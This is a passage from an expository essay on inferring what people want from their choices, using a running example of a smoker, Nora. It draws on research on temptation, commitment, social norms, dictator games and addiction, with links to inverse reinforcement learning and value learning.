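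The naive diner values the café at 10/11, or 0.91, and the nearer doughnut shop at 6/8, or 0.75, so she sets off for the café by the short route. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut now is worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth only 5, so she stops for a doughnut. The sophisticated diner foresees this, so she values the short route at 0.60, for a doughnut at step 9. The long route leads to the café and is worth 10/13, or 0.77, slightly more than the 0.75 for the nearer doughnut shop, so she takes the long route.

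Evans and colleagues then infer a diner's preferences from the path she takes. They consider many possible diners, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount, how much random noise affects their choices, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount at all. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the diners who would be more likely to take the observed path. With the distances above, k fixed at 1 and no noise, a naive diner who ends up in the second doughnut shop must value the café at between 8.25 and 12. If she valued it less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if she valued it more, she would have walked past the second one. So even a failure of self-control can show that she prefers the café.

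A person's beliefs can make this kind of preference harder to infer. In one version of the problem, a noodle shop on the long route is closed. A diner who takes that route may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way by showing them the naive and sophisticated routes. The 120 people in the first experiment had already seen the diner make two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and knew that the diner had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

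In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier trips and did not know whether the diner was well informed. The 31 people who saw the naive route and the 40 who saw the sophisticated one wrote their own explanations. This time false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, and the model agreed with the judges on the three leading explanations for each route. Temptation is less probable in the model because it explains a route only if the values of the two meals fall within a narrow range, like the range from 8.25 to 12 above. So one detour by Nora would be weak evidence even of temptation, unless the observer already knew something about her tastes and what she believed was on each street.

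This early work used a small grid of imaginary streets and measured success by agreement with human judges, who could all be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues called for more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment.

Later work in economics has clarified what choices can show about naive and sophisticated people. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) start from the problem that a record of choices omits abandoned plans. If the naive diner goes into the doughnut shop, the record includes the doughnut but not the lunch she had planned. They work out which patterns of choice a naive or a sophisticated person could have produced across many budgets. They also show that a test proposed by Blow, Browning and Crawford in 2021 is too lenient, because it accepts some spending records that no sophisticated person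 with the assumed kind of discounting would generate. The idea has had less influence on standard practice in AI. The 2024 paper on misspecification found that three choice models underlie most current inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, and none of them includes naive planning.

The sophisticated diner may well have a second-order preference not to like doughnuts. But she would take the detour with or without that preference, so the detour is not evidence of it.

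### Who accepts commitment, and who doesn't

If commitment choices are ambiguous evidence, it matters how often people make them. Lipman and Pesendorfer report three studies, published between 2004 and 2009.

Marco Casari offered people $100 sooner or $110 later, and 65% of them reversed their choice, taking the smaller sum when it was due soon and the larger one when both were far off. He then let these people commit in advance to the larger, later payment. When commitment was free, 61.5% accepted. When it reduced the later payment by $2, only 17.9% did, or roughly 12% of everyone in the experiment.

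Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered bank customers a savings account that locked their money away until a chosen date or until they reached a chosen amount. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its only benefit was the lock itself. Of those offered the account, 28.8% took it. Women whose other choices showed preference reversals were more likely to take it, but the relationship was not statistically significant for men.

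Thaler and Benartzi studied Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees agree to put part of their next pay rise into their pension. Of those offered it, 78% joined, and 80% of the joiners stayed through at least four rises. The joining rate is the highest of the three, but the commitment is the weakest, since joiners could leave and did not have to give up any current income.

These figures do not tell us how many people have second-order preferences, or even how many face temptation. Many people who are tempted have reasons to decline commitment:

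- A naive person doesn't think she needs it. The naive diner would refuse an offer to be taken to the café by the long route, because she fully expects to get there by the short one.
- Some people value a good option that they will never take. In Lipman and Pesendorfer's survey this counts as self-deception: a person who always ends up smoking may still prefer an evening on which she *could* abstain to one on which she could not.
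- The smaller menu may itself be hard to choose. If Nora has a packet in her hand when someone offers to lock it away, accepting the offer already takes self-control, and the craving can win before the real test begins.
- Commitment removes flexibility. A saver may be tempted to spend and still want access to her money in case the roof leaks.
- The price may be too high. Someone who loses $1 worth of comfort by resisting temptation will accept free commitment and refuse it at $2.

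The naive smoker is the most important case here. She may have a sincere second-order preference not to want cigarettes, but she turns down help because she believes she is about to stop. An observer who treats every refusal as a sign of contentment will wrongly infer that she is content with wanting cigarettes.

Other people commit without being tempted. A saver may lock up her money so that relatives cannot borrow it. A smoker may hand over her cigarettes because her insurer gives a discount for doing so, or because her husband is watching. A traveler may choose a hotel that bans smoking because it has better beds. The observer can check for such reasons by removing the discount or the audience and seeing whether the smoker still commits.

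The temptation accounts also differ on who wants commitment. In the discounting model, a sophisticated diner who expects to resist the doughnut has no reason to take a detour. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may still take one because resisting is unpleasant. A smoker who reliably abstains at parties yet pays to keep cigarettes out of her house therefore looks more like their smoker with a v of 3 than like the sophisticated diner. Her behavior helps us choose between theories of temptation, but it doesn't show what she thinks of her craving.

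### Offering to change the desire

Liu (2025), a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, asks how wishing we didn't have a preference differs from struggling with self-control. Some cases suggest that either can occur without the other. A workaholic may wish that she cared less about work, even though she has plenty of discipline and work isn't a temptation for her. A dieter may struggle to resist cake without wishing that he disliked it.

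We can test whether a person wants to change a desire by offering her a way to change it and seeing whether she takes it. People sometimes do this for themselves, through what they choose to read and watch. Stanford's business school describes research by Wheeler in which someone who wished she liked Hillary Clinton more than she did was likely to seek out favourable information about her. Similarly, if Nora deliberately looks for documentaries about lung cancer, she may be trying to weaken her taste for cigarettes, or she may just be curious about cancer.

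A pill that ended the craving would be a cleaner test. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, a perfect pill would set v to 0 for both smoking and abstaining. The smoker in the table above would then value the larger menu at max[5, 1] − 0 = 5, the same value she gets if someone locks the cigarettes away. Under the formula, she should be indifferent between the pill and the lock. If a person strictly prefers the pill, she seems to care about the craving itself and not only about what it makes her do. Frankfurt's physician would instead keep the craving and take the lock.

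The comparison is imperfect, partly because the pill works everywhere while the lock works in only one room. The locked cabinet may also leave her craving cigarettes all evening, which is unpleasant even for someone who has no view on what sort of person she wants to be. And if she wants the pill only to protect her lungs, she prefers to be without the craving merely as a means to that end. The observer could test for this by offering her harmless cigarettes. If she still wanted the pill, her objection would be to the craving itself.

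Suppose someone offers Nora a free pill that permanently ends any craving for cigarettes, and she can take it in secret. She can't be refusing because of the price, and the secrecy means she can't take it to impress her sister or refuse it to please her smoking friends. The table shows invented probabilities that she would accept under each explanation, and how her decision changes the posteriors.

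| Explanation | Before the offer | Probability of accepting | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker who lies | 6% | .1 | 1% | 12% |
| Unwilling smoker | 45% | .8 | 70% | 18% |
| Smokes only in company | 19% | .2 | 8% | 32% |
| Cares what companions want, not about smoking | 20% | .3 | 12% | 28% |
| No settled preference | 10% | .5 | 9% | 10% |

If Nora accepts, the probability that she is an unwilling smoker rises from 45% to 70%, which for the first time makes this explanation more likely than all the others combined. If she refuses, the probability falls to 18%, and the most likely explanation becomes that she smokes only in company, at 32%. Her answer would be very informative partly because the observer can't predict it. Averaged over the five explanations, the probability that she accepts is 51%.

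The pill is most useful for distinguishing the unwilling smoker from the companion-pleaser, who were hard to tell apart from the first three observations. The companion-pleaser has little or no craving, so she has little reason to take a pill that removes it, especially when nobody will know. If Nora took the pill, the unwilling smoker would lead by 61% to 20%, even with equal priors for all five explanations.

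The probabilities in the table allow for a few false signals. An unwilling smoker might distrust the pill, and a person with no craving might take it as a precaution. But .8 may be too high a probability of acceptance for unwilling smokers if many of them are naive. Suppose only half would accept, because the rest are sure they can stop without help. A refusal would then lower the probability that Nora is an unwilling smoker from 45% to 36%, which would still be the most probable explanation. If Nora refuses, the observer should therefore find out whether she expects to be smoking next year. If she says she will have quit by then, and she said the same last year, her refusal is much weaker evidence about whether she wants to keep the craving.

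## Testing for conditional preferences and for preferences about what others want

If Nora refuses the secret pill, the two most probable explanations are that she smokes only in company and that she cares what her companions want. Neither involves a preference about her own preferences. An observer can test both explanations by changing the circumstances and watching what she chooses next. If she smokes only in company, she should act differently when she is alone. If she wants to please her companions, her choice should depend on whether they know what she does and care about it. Her past choices are weaker evidence, because it is easy to find conditions that fit choices she has already made.

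### Preferences with conditions attached

In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example of a conditional higher-order preference in which someone would want to believe a claim if there were strong arguments for it. Nora might similarly want to lose her craving only if a scan showed damage to her lungs. She would then refuse the pill before the scan and accept it after a bad result. An observer who offered her the pill only before the scan would wrongly conclude that she was content with her craving.

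An observer who knows that a preference is conditional still has to find out what the condition is. Some people would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of their friends dropped it. Showing them a scan wouldn't change what they want. The observer needs to know which facts would change the person's mind, but not exactly how to word the condition. For example, he needn't decide between "Nora wants to lose her craving if it is damaging her lungs" and "Nora wants to lose any craving that damages her lungs", because both predict the same choices.

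A taste can also depend on what the person has recently had. In Armstrong's example, someone chooses an apple each day from Monday to Friday and an orange on Saturday. He may prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or he may want the orange only because he is bored with apples. To tell these apart, we could give him only oranges from Monday to Friday and offer both fruits on Saturday. He will take another orange if he has a weekend taste for oranges, and an apple if he gets bored with eating the same fruit. An observer who only counted the original choices would conclude that he likes apples more, and might buy him a large bag of them when he is tired of them.

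Nora's refusal of the carton could have a similar cause. If she smoked a whole packet at the party, she may have turned down two hundred more cigarettes the next day only because she had just smoked so many. Her friend could test this by repeating the offer a week later.

Asking people what they will want doesn't solve the problem, because they can be wrong. Suppose the fruit eater wants an apple today and will want an orange tomorrow, but expects to want an apple then too. If we ask him now, he will sincerely request two apples. Armstrong considers this a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time rather than at a single moment. He adds that a higher-order preference could, in theory, give the right answer even at a single moment. If the man wants to be able to follow his different tastes at different times, he would rather choose tomorrow than have us put an apple aside for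 him today, even though he wrongly expects to want the apple. Someone with this preference has a reason unrelated to temptation to turn down commitment choices.

Forecasts become harder to interpret when they concern a situation far from the person's present life. Suppose Nora has a secure, well-paid job, and we want to know what she would want if she lost it. All of these could be true:

- If she lost her job, she would want to smoke more, for comfort.
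- She now thinks that if she lost her job, she would want to give up, to save money.
- She now thinks that if she lost her job, she would give up with the help of her employer's free clinic.

Nora's plan to use the clinic rests on a mistake, since the clinic is open only to employees, so we can discount the plan. Her wish to save money is a real preference that she has today, but it concerns a future self who may not share it. She does not have the wish to smoke for comfort and may never have it. Whether she would might also depend on how she lost the job, since redundancy with a generous payment could leave her wanting quite different things from dismissal for drinking. What she says now is therefore good evidence of what she currently wants for that situation, but weak evidence of what she would want once she was in it. To learn what she would want then, it would be better to look at people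 like her who have already lost their jobs.

### Manners or muddle

The dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket is originally Amartya Sen's, from a paper that questions whether choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his version. Let x be taking nothing, y an apple and z a second apple. The guest's choices are

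C({x, y}) = x

C({x, y, z}) = y

where C gives the option she takes from each menu. Like Erna's choices, these violate property α, because she takes y only from the larger menu.

An old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser has the same form. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. If x is apple, y is blueberry and z is cherry, the two formulas describe his choices exactly, even though the dinner guest is being polite and Morgenbesser is being absurd.

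Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as her objectives, values or norms. The same kind of reversal can also happen because the person learns something from the menu. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura retell, a man would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but he stays at home when the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He learns from the offer that the house has cocaine in it. He prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, but would rather stay at home than have tea in a house with it.

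*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* describes research in *Biology Letters* suggesting that some apparently irrational animal choices resemble the best available strategy, because the presence or absence of an alternative carries information.

We could even explain Morgenbesser's switch from apple to blueberry pie this way. Perhaps the restaurant has cherry pie only when its best baker is working, and her blueberry pie is superb. To test this explanation, the waitress could tell him that the best baker is in today but there is no cherry pie. He should still switch to blueberry. If he sticks with apple, learning that the baker was in was not what made him switch.

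Manners need a different treatment. Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids a person to take from it. She then takes her favourite of the remaining options. For the dinner guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking y from {x, y}. With that entry, both her choices fit an ordinary preference for an apple over nothing. When one apple was left, she had only one permissible option, so her refusal is no evidence that she dislikes apples.

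Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on what the list can contain, because they want to represent any norm. An observer explaining someone's behaviour should be stricter, because otherwise they could fit any record of choices by assuming a norm against whatever the person didn't take from each menu. They could even explain Morgenbesser's choices by assuming a norm against ordering apple pie when cherry is available. We believe in the norm about the last apple because we have seen other guests follow it, and the guest herself would probably admit to it.

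### How easily extra conditions fit

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, make this danger precise. Suppose we know which single option a person picks from every possible menu drawn from n options. We try to explain her choices with several orderings, each of which ranks all n options from best to worst. The explanation succeeds if, for every menu, at least one ordering ranks the option she picked above all the others on that menu. Kalai and colleagues prove that n − 1 orderings are enough, whatever she picks.

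To prove this, let b be any option that she did not take from the full menu of n options. For each of the other n − 1 options, there is an ordering that puts that option first and b second. Whenever she took something other than b, the ordering with that option first explains her choice. If she took b, the menu can't have been the full one, so some option was missing. The ordering that puts the missing option first explains this choice, because b is the best of what was left.

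For three pies, two orderings are enough. With cherry as b, they are

apple > cherry > blueberry

blueberry > cherry > apple

Morgenbesser followed the apple ordering when he had two pies to choose from and the blueberry ordering when he had three. But these two orderings fit 16 of the 24 possible patterns of choice from the menus with two or three pies. They rank every pair of pies in opposite ways, so either choice from a pair fits one of them. In the other eight patterns, he takes cherry when all three pies are available, and a different pair of orderings fits those. The claim that Morgenbesser has two moods therefore rules out no pattern of choice if we work out what the moods are after seeing what he chose.

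Kalai and colleagues also show that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 orderings can explain shrinks towards zero. With 20 options, their bound implies that fewer than one pattern in 500 can be explained by fewer than 19 orderings. So if somebody's choices among 20 things fit just two orderings, one for when she is alone and one for when she has company, those orderings do explain something, because haphazard choices would almost never fit so few.

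The number of orderings is still a crude measure of how complicated an explanation is. If someone at a tea party always takes the second-largest of n slices of cake, explaining her choices takes log₂ n orderings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices. Yet a wish not to look greedy explains them all. If a voter always picks the middle of n candidates on a left–right scale, explaining his choices takes more than n − 6√n orderings, which is more than 40 for 100 candidates, although his rule can be written in one line. Kalai and colleagues accept this. Their method deliberately ignores context, and they agree with Sen that we should include any known motive, such as the fear of looking greedy, in the description of the options. They also note that an explanation with two orderings is more appealing if it is easy to say when each applies.

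Other theories with several motives are similarly flexible. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, a person's choices come from combining the utilities of several selves, in a way that can depend on which options are available. Under an added assumption, five "reasons" are generally enough to account for each "mistake".

### Testing a condition

An observer can test explanations of a person's choices by varying one condition at a time, predicting the next choice before it happens, and penalizing each explanation for every condition it adds.

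Nora's parties usually combine friends, alcohol and a late hour, so her behaviour at them can't show which of these makes her smoke. A friend could offer her a cigarette over morning coffee with the usual crowd, and another on an evening when she is drinking wine alone at home. If company makes her smoke, she should accept at coffee and refuse at home, and if alcohol does, she should do the opposite. If the true explanation predicts each choice correctly 90% of the time, each choice favours one explanation over the other by a factor of 9, and two choices that support the same explanation favour it by a factor of 81.

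The observer should make the prediction in advance because even a few conditions allow many possible rules. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight circumstances, and so 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for when Nora accepts and when she refuses. If we see one choice in each circumstance, one of the 256 will fit perfectly whatever she chooses. But if a rule written down beforehand predicts her next five choices correctly, the chance that coin tosses would have done as well is 1 in 32.

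Suppose Nora accepts nine cigarettes over several weeks, none of them on a Tuesday, and then refuses a tenth on a Tuesday. One explanation is that she has a steady taste for cigarettes and accepts 90% of the time, whatever the day. Another is that she refuses 90% of the time on Tuesdays and accepts 90% of the time on other days. Her choices are nine times as likely under the Tuesday rule, because the refusal has a 90% probability under that rule and only 10% under a steady taste.

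But the observer might also have blamed the refusal on rain, a menthol brand, a bad day at work or something else. Say there were 20 such exceptions, of which only Tuesdays fit the record, and he thought beforehand that a steady taste was as likely as all 20 exceptions together. The Tuesday rule then starts with a twentieth of the probability of the steady taste. After the ten choices, the odds of the Tuesday rule against the steady taste are 9 to 20, so the steady taste is still more than twice as likely. A rule with two exceptions would start with an even lower probability, because there are 190 ways to choose two exceptions from 20.

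What Nora does on the next Tuesday matters far more than the story about the last one. If she refuses again, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of the Tuesday rule. If she accepts, they become 20 to 1 in favour of the steady taste.

Even when a condition passes such tests, we may not know why it matters. If Nora smokes with friends and never alone, she may enjoy cigarettes more in company, or she may accept them because her friends want her to.

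### A term for what someone else wants

To separate these possibilities, we can split the value of a choice in two:

U(x) = own(x) + s × other(x)

Here own(x) is how much the person likes x for herself, other(x) is how much she believes another person wants her to choose x, and s is how sensitive she is to that. If s is 0, she ignores what she believes the other person wants. The table uses invented numbers, with s = 0.5.

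| Choice | own | other | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a cigarette the host is keen to share | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the last apple, which the host wants | 2 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take one of two apples | 2 | 0 | 2 |

This person accepts a cigarette she would rather not smoke and refuses an apple she would like to eat. Her tastes stay the same throughout. When a second apple appears, the host no longer minds which she takes, and she takes an apple.

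A single choice shows only the total of a person's own preference and their preference about what others want. Somebody who dislikes apples a little, with own(apple) at −0.5, and doesn't care what the host wants would leave the last apple too. To separate the two, the observer has to change what the other person wants while keeping everything else the same. The host could mention that he is allergic to apples. In Nora's case, the host could leave an open packet of cigarettes in the kitchen and go to bed. If she takes a cigarette whenever he holds out the packet and never takes one from the kitchen, she probably smokes for his sake.

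The second term depends on what Nora *believes* the other person wants, and she may be wrong. Suppose the host would rather keep his last cigarettes and offers her one only because he thinks she wants it. She accepts only because she thinks he wants to share. An observer would infer that she wanted to smoke and that he wanted to share, although neither of them wanted her to smoke.

People also care about what somebody intended. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept the offer at 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, but varied the proposer's alternative. More than four in ten responders rejected the offer when the proposer could have offered an even split, compared with fewer than one in ten when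 his only alternative was to keep all 10.

We can express this by making other(x) depend on the proposer's intention. Suppose that accepting an offer lowers the responder's utility by s for every unit by which the proposer gave her less than he could have. If he could have given her 5, accepting 2 is worth 2 − 3s, so she rejects the offer if s is more than 2/3. If he could only have given her less, nothing is subtracted and she accepts. This is only one simple way to model a dislike of unkindness, but it shows why Falk and colleagues question defining the utility of an action by its consequences alone. The responder faces the same two options with the same payoffs in both cases. Only the alternative that the proposer turned down is different, so an observer who records only the responder's options will miss it.

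### Paying to leave quietly

Concern for what another person expects can make someone look generous. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with a dictator game, in which one student, the dictator, divides $10 with an anonymous receiver who cannot refuse or retaliate. In their first study, 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University decided to give an average of $2.40. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

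Dictators who care only about how much money they and the receiver get should not accept the offer to leave. By staying, a selfish dictator can keep $10, and a generous one can keep $9 and give the receiver $1. But 11 of the 40 dictators accepted, including nine who had planned to give something away.

Dana and colleagues suggest a utility function that would explain this:

U = X − m − s × |e − m|

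X is the money the dictator starts with, m is her gift, and e is the gift she thinks the receiver expects. (The paper uses different letters for e and s.) Suppose she thinks the receiver expects $5. Her utility is 5 if she gives $5 and 10 − 5s if she gives nothing. If she leaves, she keeps $9 and the receiver expects nothing, so her utility is 9. A dictator with s above 1 would give $5 if she had to stay, but would rather leave. One with s between 0.2 and 1 would give nothing if she stayed, but would pay $1 to avoid disappointing the receiver. The second case fits the two dictators who had planned to keep everything and left anyway.

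Dictators might also have left because they disliked having to choose, wanted to escape responsibility for the receiver, or thought the experimenters expected them to accept. The second study tested these possibilities by changing what the receiver would know. In a private version of the game, receivers got any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for other tasks, so they never knew anybody had divided $10. Dictators still faced the same decision and got the same offer of $9, but only one of 24 took it, compared with nine of 21 in a repeat of the original game.

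This result is also relevant to research on second-order preferences. Ji's model allows for a person who feels guilty when she falls short of her own ideals and pays to avoid the chance to live up to them. She should want to leave the private game as well, since her ideals do not depend on what the receiver knows. Most of the dictators who left seem to have been concerned about the receiver's expectations, not their own characters.

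The samples were small, and all the participants came through one university. The formula also doesn't account for everyone. If the receiver expects $5, no dictator who follows it would stay and give money away. But across the two ordinary versions of the game, 26 of 61 dictators stayed and gave money, while 17 left after planning to give something. Dana and colleagues accept that some people have a genuine concern for others' welfare.

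Other experiments have changed what people know. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, kept the payoffs the same and found that more people betrayed another participant's trust when the betrayal would stay hidden. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 telephone experiment in which an African American caller told white Americans that he had spent his last dime on a wrong number and needed a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. An observer who counted only completed requests would have overestimated how much the liberals wanted to help.

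We can learn about Nora's preferences by watching what she does before anyone offers her a cigarette. If she slips away whenever the host reaches for his packet, and accepts one when she doesn't get away in time, her acceptances are very weak evidence that she wants to smoke.

### Paying for everyone to leave

What a person wants can depend on what a whole group is doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because their stated price affected whether the deal went ahead but not how much they would receive.

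Bursztyn and colleagues asked students for a price in three situations. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, she would leave after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at her university to leave in return for money. In the third, all the participating students would leave, including her, and she said how much she would need, or would pay, for that to happen. The table gives the average prices, with a minus sign where students would pay.

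| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when other participants have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average student needed $55 to give up TikTok on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to give it up. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave.

Bursztyn and colleagues' explanation is that being off a platform is worse when everyone else is on it. Let u(1, X) be the utility of using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the utility of not using it. If nobody uses it, utility is 0. Both platforms are free, so we can ignore price. The value of staying on while others do is then u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the value of the platform's existence is u(1, X). For TikTok, the averages are 55 and −24, so u(0, X) is about −79. On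 this reading, a student who was off TikTok while others used it would be about $79 worse off over the four weeks than if it didn't exist. Using it would also leave her worse off, but only by $24. When asked why they stayed, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

The experiment suggests that most students who use TikTok every day and wish it didn't exist have a conditional preference: they would want to leave if others did too. Some may be what Frankfurt calls unwilling addicts. But an unwilling addict who knew she had a problem should be glad to have her own account deactivated, whatever others do, and 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted money to leave on their own. At least 52% of TikTok users therefore both wanted money to leave on their own and would have paid for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues note that this preference doesn't require a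 lack of self-control. An addict who didn't know she had a problem might also demand money to leave on her own, but she would have less reason to pay for everyone else to leave too.

The dollar figures are uncertain for two reasons. The joint deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely had an even stronger preference for everyone leaving, so the averages may understate the effect. On the other hand, only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have liked the platforms less than other students do.

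Some students might also have paid because they disliked large technology companies or seeing other people stare at their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this by repeating the experiment with map apps, whose non-users should feel much less left out. Students valued the existence of map apps highly, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies is unlikely to explain the result. But if a student wanted to ban TikTok because she disapproved of other people enjoying it, her preference would be very different from a fear of missing out, and adding the two together would be hard to justify.

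### Prude and Lewd

An example Sen published in 1970 shows how much can go wrong when we count such preferences. One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* can go to a man called Prude, a man called Lewd, or nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more. He would least like nobody to read it.

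The numbers in this table are invented to match those rankings. The last column shows only how much each man likes or dislikes reading the book himself.

| Outcome | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Total | Total from own reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | −2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Lewd reads it | −4 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count all of each man's preferences, Prude should read the book, even though he dislikes it and Lewd would enjoy it. If we count only what each man feels about his own reading, the order of the three outcomes reverses and Lewd gets the book.

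Sen used the example to show that two attractive principles conflict. One is that each man should decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" should beat "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" should beat "nobody". The other is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it should win. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude" should beat "Lewd". Each outcome loses to another, so none is best.

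The example also shows how behaviour can mislead an observer about someone's preferences. Suppose Prude has the book and reads it to the end because he knows that Lewd will read it if he doesn't. An observer who sees only that Prude read it will conclude that he likes the novel. The observer can find out what Prude thinks of the book itself by giving him a new copy after Lewd has moved abroad, because Prude will throw it away once his choice no longer affects whether Lewd reads it.

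## When lying or inconsistency is the simpler explanation

Nora's remark to her sister is the main evidence that she is an unwilling smoker. But a contented smoker might say the same thing to a sister who disapproves. A sceptic could extend this to nearly everybody who says they regret a habit, arguing that they do what they like and say they wish they were different so that other people won't criticise them. If so, we can explain Nora's behaviour by a taste for cigarettes and a wish to avoid criticism, without second-order preferences.

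### Regret as an excuse

Bryan Caplan's *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) gives the fullest defence of this view. Economists explain behaviour by preferences, which are what a person wants to do, and constraints, which limit what she can do. Flu is a constraint, because someone who has it can't walk as far or as fast as usual. Caplan argues that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference, and that a heavy drinker can stay sober but would rather drink, even if he loses his job or his family as a result. Caplan doesn't find this puzzling, because people make trade-offs differently.

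Many drinkers say they want to stop. Caplan responds to this objection by arguing that expressing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions". A man who tells his wife he is desperate to change will probably get more patience from her than one who says he prefers drinking to spending time with her.

In a 2018 Econlib post, Caplan compares "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which usually means the speaker would rather do something else. In a 2020 reply to a critic, he adds that heavy drinkers use the excuse so casually that they don't experience it as deception. I think this is the most persuasive version of the view, because it assumes only ordinary manners, not thousands of deliberate liars. If contented and unwilling drinkers say the same words about equally often, we can learn almost nothing from those words about which kind of drinker is speaking.

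Caplan also doubts that many people are seriously divided against themselves. If they were, he says, stickK.com, a website that sells commitment, would be a tech giant instead of "a rounding error". Demand for paid commitment does seem low, but a naive smoker who expects to quit next week won't pay for it, no matter how much she hates her craving.

Yet Caplan accepts that some of these wishes are real. In a 2019 post on Econlib, he distinguishes preferences from meta-preferences and guesses that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. Given the cravings they have, they prefer to keep drinking. He thinks such conflicts are everywhere, since almost everyone would like to be less lazy or more patient. So Caplan thinks regret is a convenient excuse but also often sincere, and he doesn't say how to tell which it is in a given case. His guess in the 2018 post that perhaps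 95% of alcoholics simply value drink more than family doesn't help, because someone can value drink more and still wish he didn't.

### What a gun to the head can show

Caplan's main test for separating preferences from constraints is the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If pointing a gun at a drinker makes him stop, he was able to stop all along, and his drinking was a preference. If the gun makes no difference, as with a paralysed man told to walk, the person very probably couldn't have done otherwise. Milder incentives can serve the same purpose. Caplan cites research in which a high percentage of heavy alcohol and drug users quit abruptly for a moderate payment.

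This is good evidence that many drinkers can stop, at least for a while. But it doesn't help us decide whether Nora is content with her craving. A contented smoker and an unwilling one would both put out a cigarette at gunpoint. If both are almost certain to do so, seeing it happen barely changes the odds that a smoker is one or the other.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that the test also fails to distinguish preferences from constraints. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, he imagines stopping, exhausted, after a 5 km run. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and he manages it. The demon repeats such threats until he collapses at 7.1 km. According to the test, he merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was constrained from running 7.2 km, although the same exhaustion explains both.

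Alexander's migraine example is more useful here. Someone with a migraine would leave her dark room and go to a loud party if held at gunpoint, so the test implies that she stays in the dark because she prefers to. Given the pain, in a sense she does. But an observer who recorded only that preference might buy her thicker curtains when she wants a painkiller. To find out what she thinks of the migraine, we have to offer her a way to end it, just as we offered Nora a pill.

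Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, explains how a person could respond to a threat at gunpoint and still regularly do things she doesn't want to do. He thinks Caplan's view depends on the assumption that people always do what they most want at that moment. Sripada's own model has two sources of motivation. *Pulses* are spontaneous urges and thoughts that lead to action unless blocked. *Goals* are more stable and closer to a person's considered judgments. People can use their goals to block pulses, but this ability is limited.

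Some of the evidence for this model comes from laboratory tasks. To name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, people must suppress an urge to read the word. In brain-imaging studies, smokers have looked at pictures of cigarettes and either experienced the craving or tried to reduce it. When they try to reduce it, activity typically rises in brain regions associated with control, and the more active those regions are, the less active the regions associated with reward.

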